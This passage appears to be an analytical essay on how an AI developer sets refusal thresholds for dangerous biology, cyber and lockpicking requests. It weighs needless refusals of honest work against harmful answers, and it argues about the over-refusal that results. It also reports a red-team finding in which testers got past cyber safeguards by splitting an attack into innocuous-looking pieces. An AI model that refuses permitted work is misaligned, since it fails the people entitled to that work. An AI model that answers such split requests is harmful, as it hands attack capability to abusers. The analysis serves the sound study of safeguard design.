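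In biology, the dispute is about how to compare many small losses with one enormous one. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. If answering a dangerous request did a million times as much harm as needlessly refusing an honest one, the threshold for refusal would be about a one-in-a-million chance that the request is dangerous, and a great many honest questions about viruses would exceed it. A developer could then reasonably choose a norm that it knows is too broad.

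That argument needs limits, or it would justify refusing to discuss biology at all. A needless refusal may itself do harm when it delays work on a vaccine. The harm counted for a miss should be only what the answer adds, which is small if the person could easily find the same information elsewhere. And nobody can estimate probabilities near one in a million well enough to apply such a threshold exactly. Anthropic itself moved the boundary after releasing Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. In the million-request example, an 85% cut that removed only mistaken refusals would raise the share of refusals that are correct from 0.9% to about 6%.

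A developer can also apply different boundaries to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Both sides of the threshold rule support this arrangement, because vetting lowers the probability that a request is harmful, and a research laboratory loses more from a needless refusal than a curious member of the public does.

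Using a filter for the deliberately broad norm may also avoid affecting other subjects. Extra refusals in a model's training data can spread to harmless requests, such as questions about locksmithing, but a biology filter can be very cautious without changing how the model answers them.

Even a broad boundary can fail if the system judges each request separately. Outside testers who spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards got around them by splitting a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. In four sessions they obtained a working attack, always with help from a less capable second model. Each piece was unlikely to be harmful when judged alone, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also have blocked much ordinary security work.

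Theft gives much less reason for a broad norm. The loss from one burglary is serious but limited, and a burglar can learn about locks from a library book. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should answer the locksmith question at p = 0.04. A developer who wanted it to refuse would have to argue that helping a burglar is more than 24 times as bad as turning away a locked-out owner.
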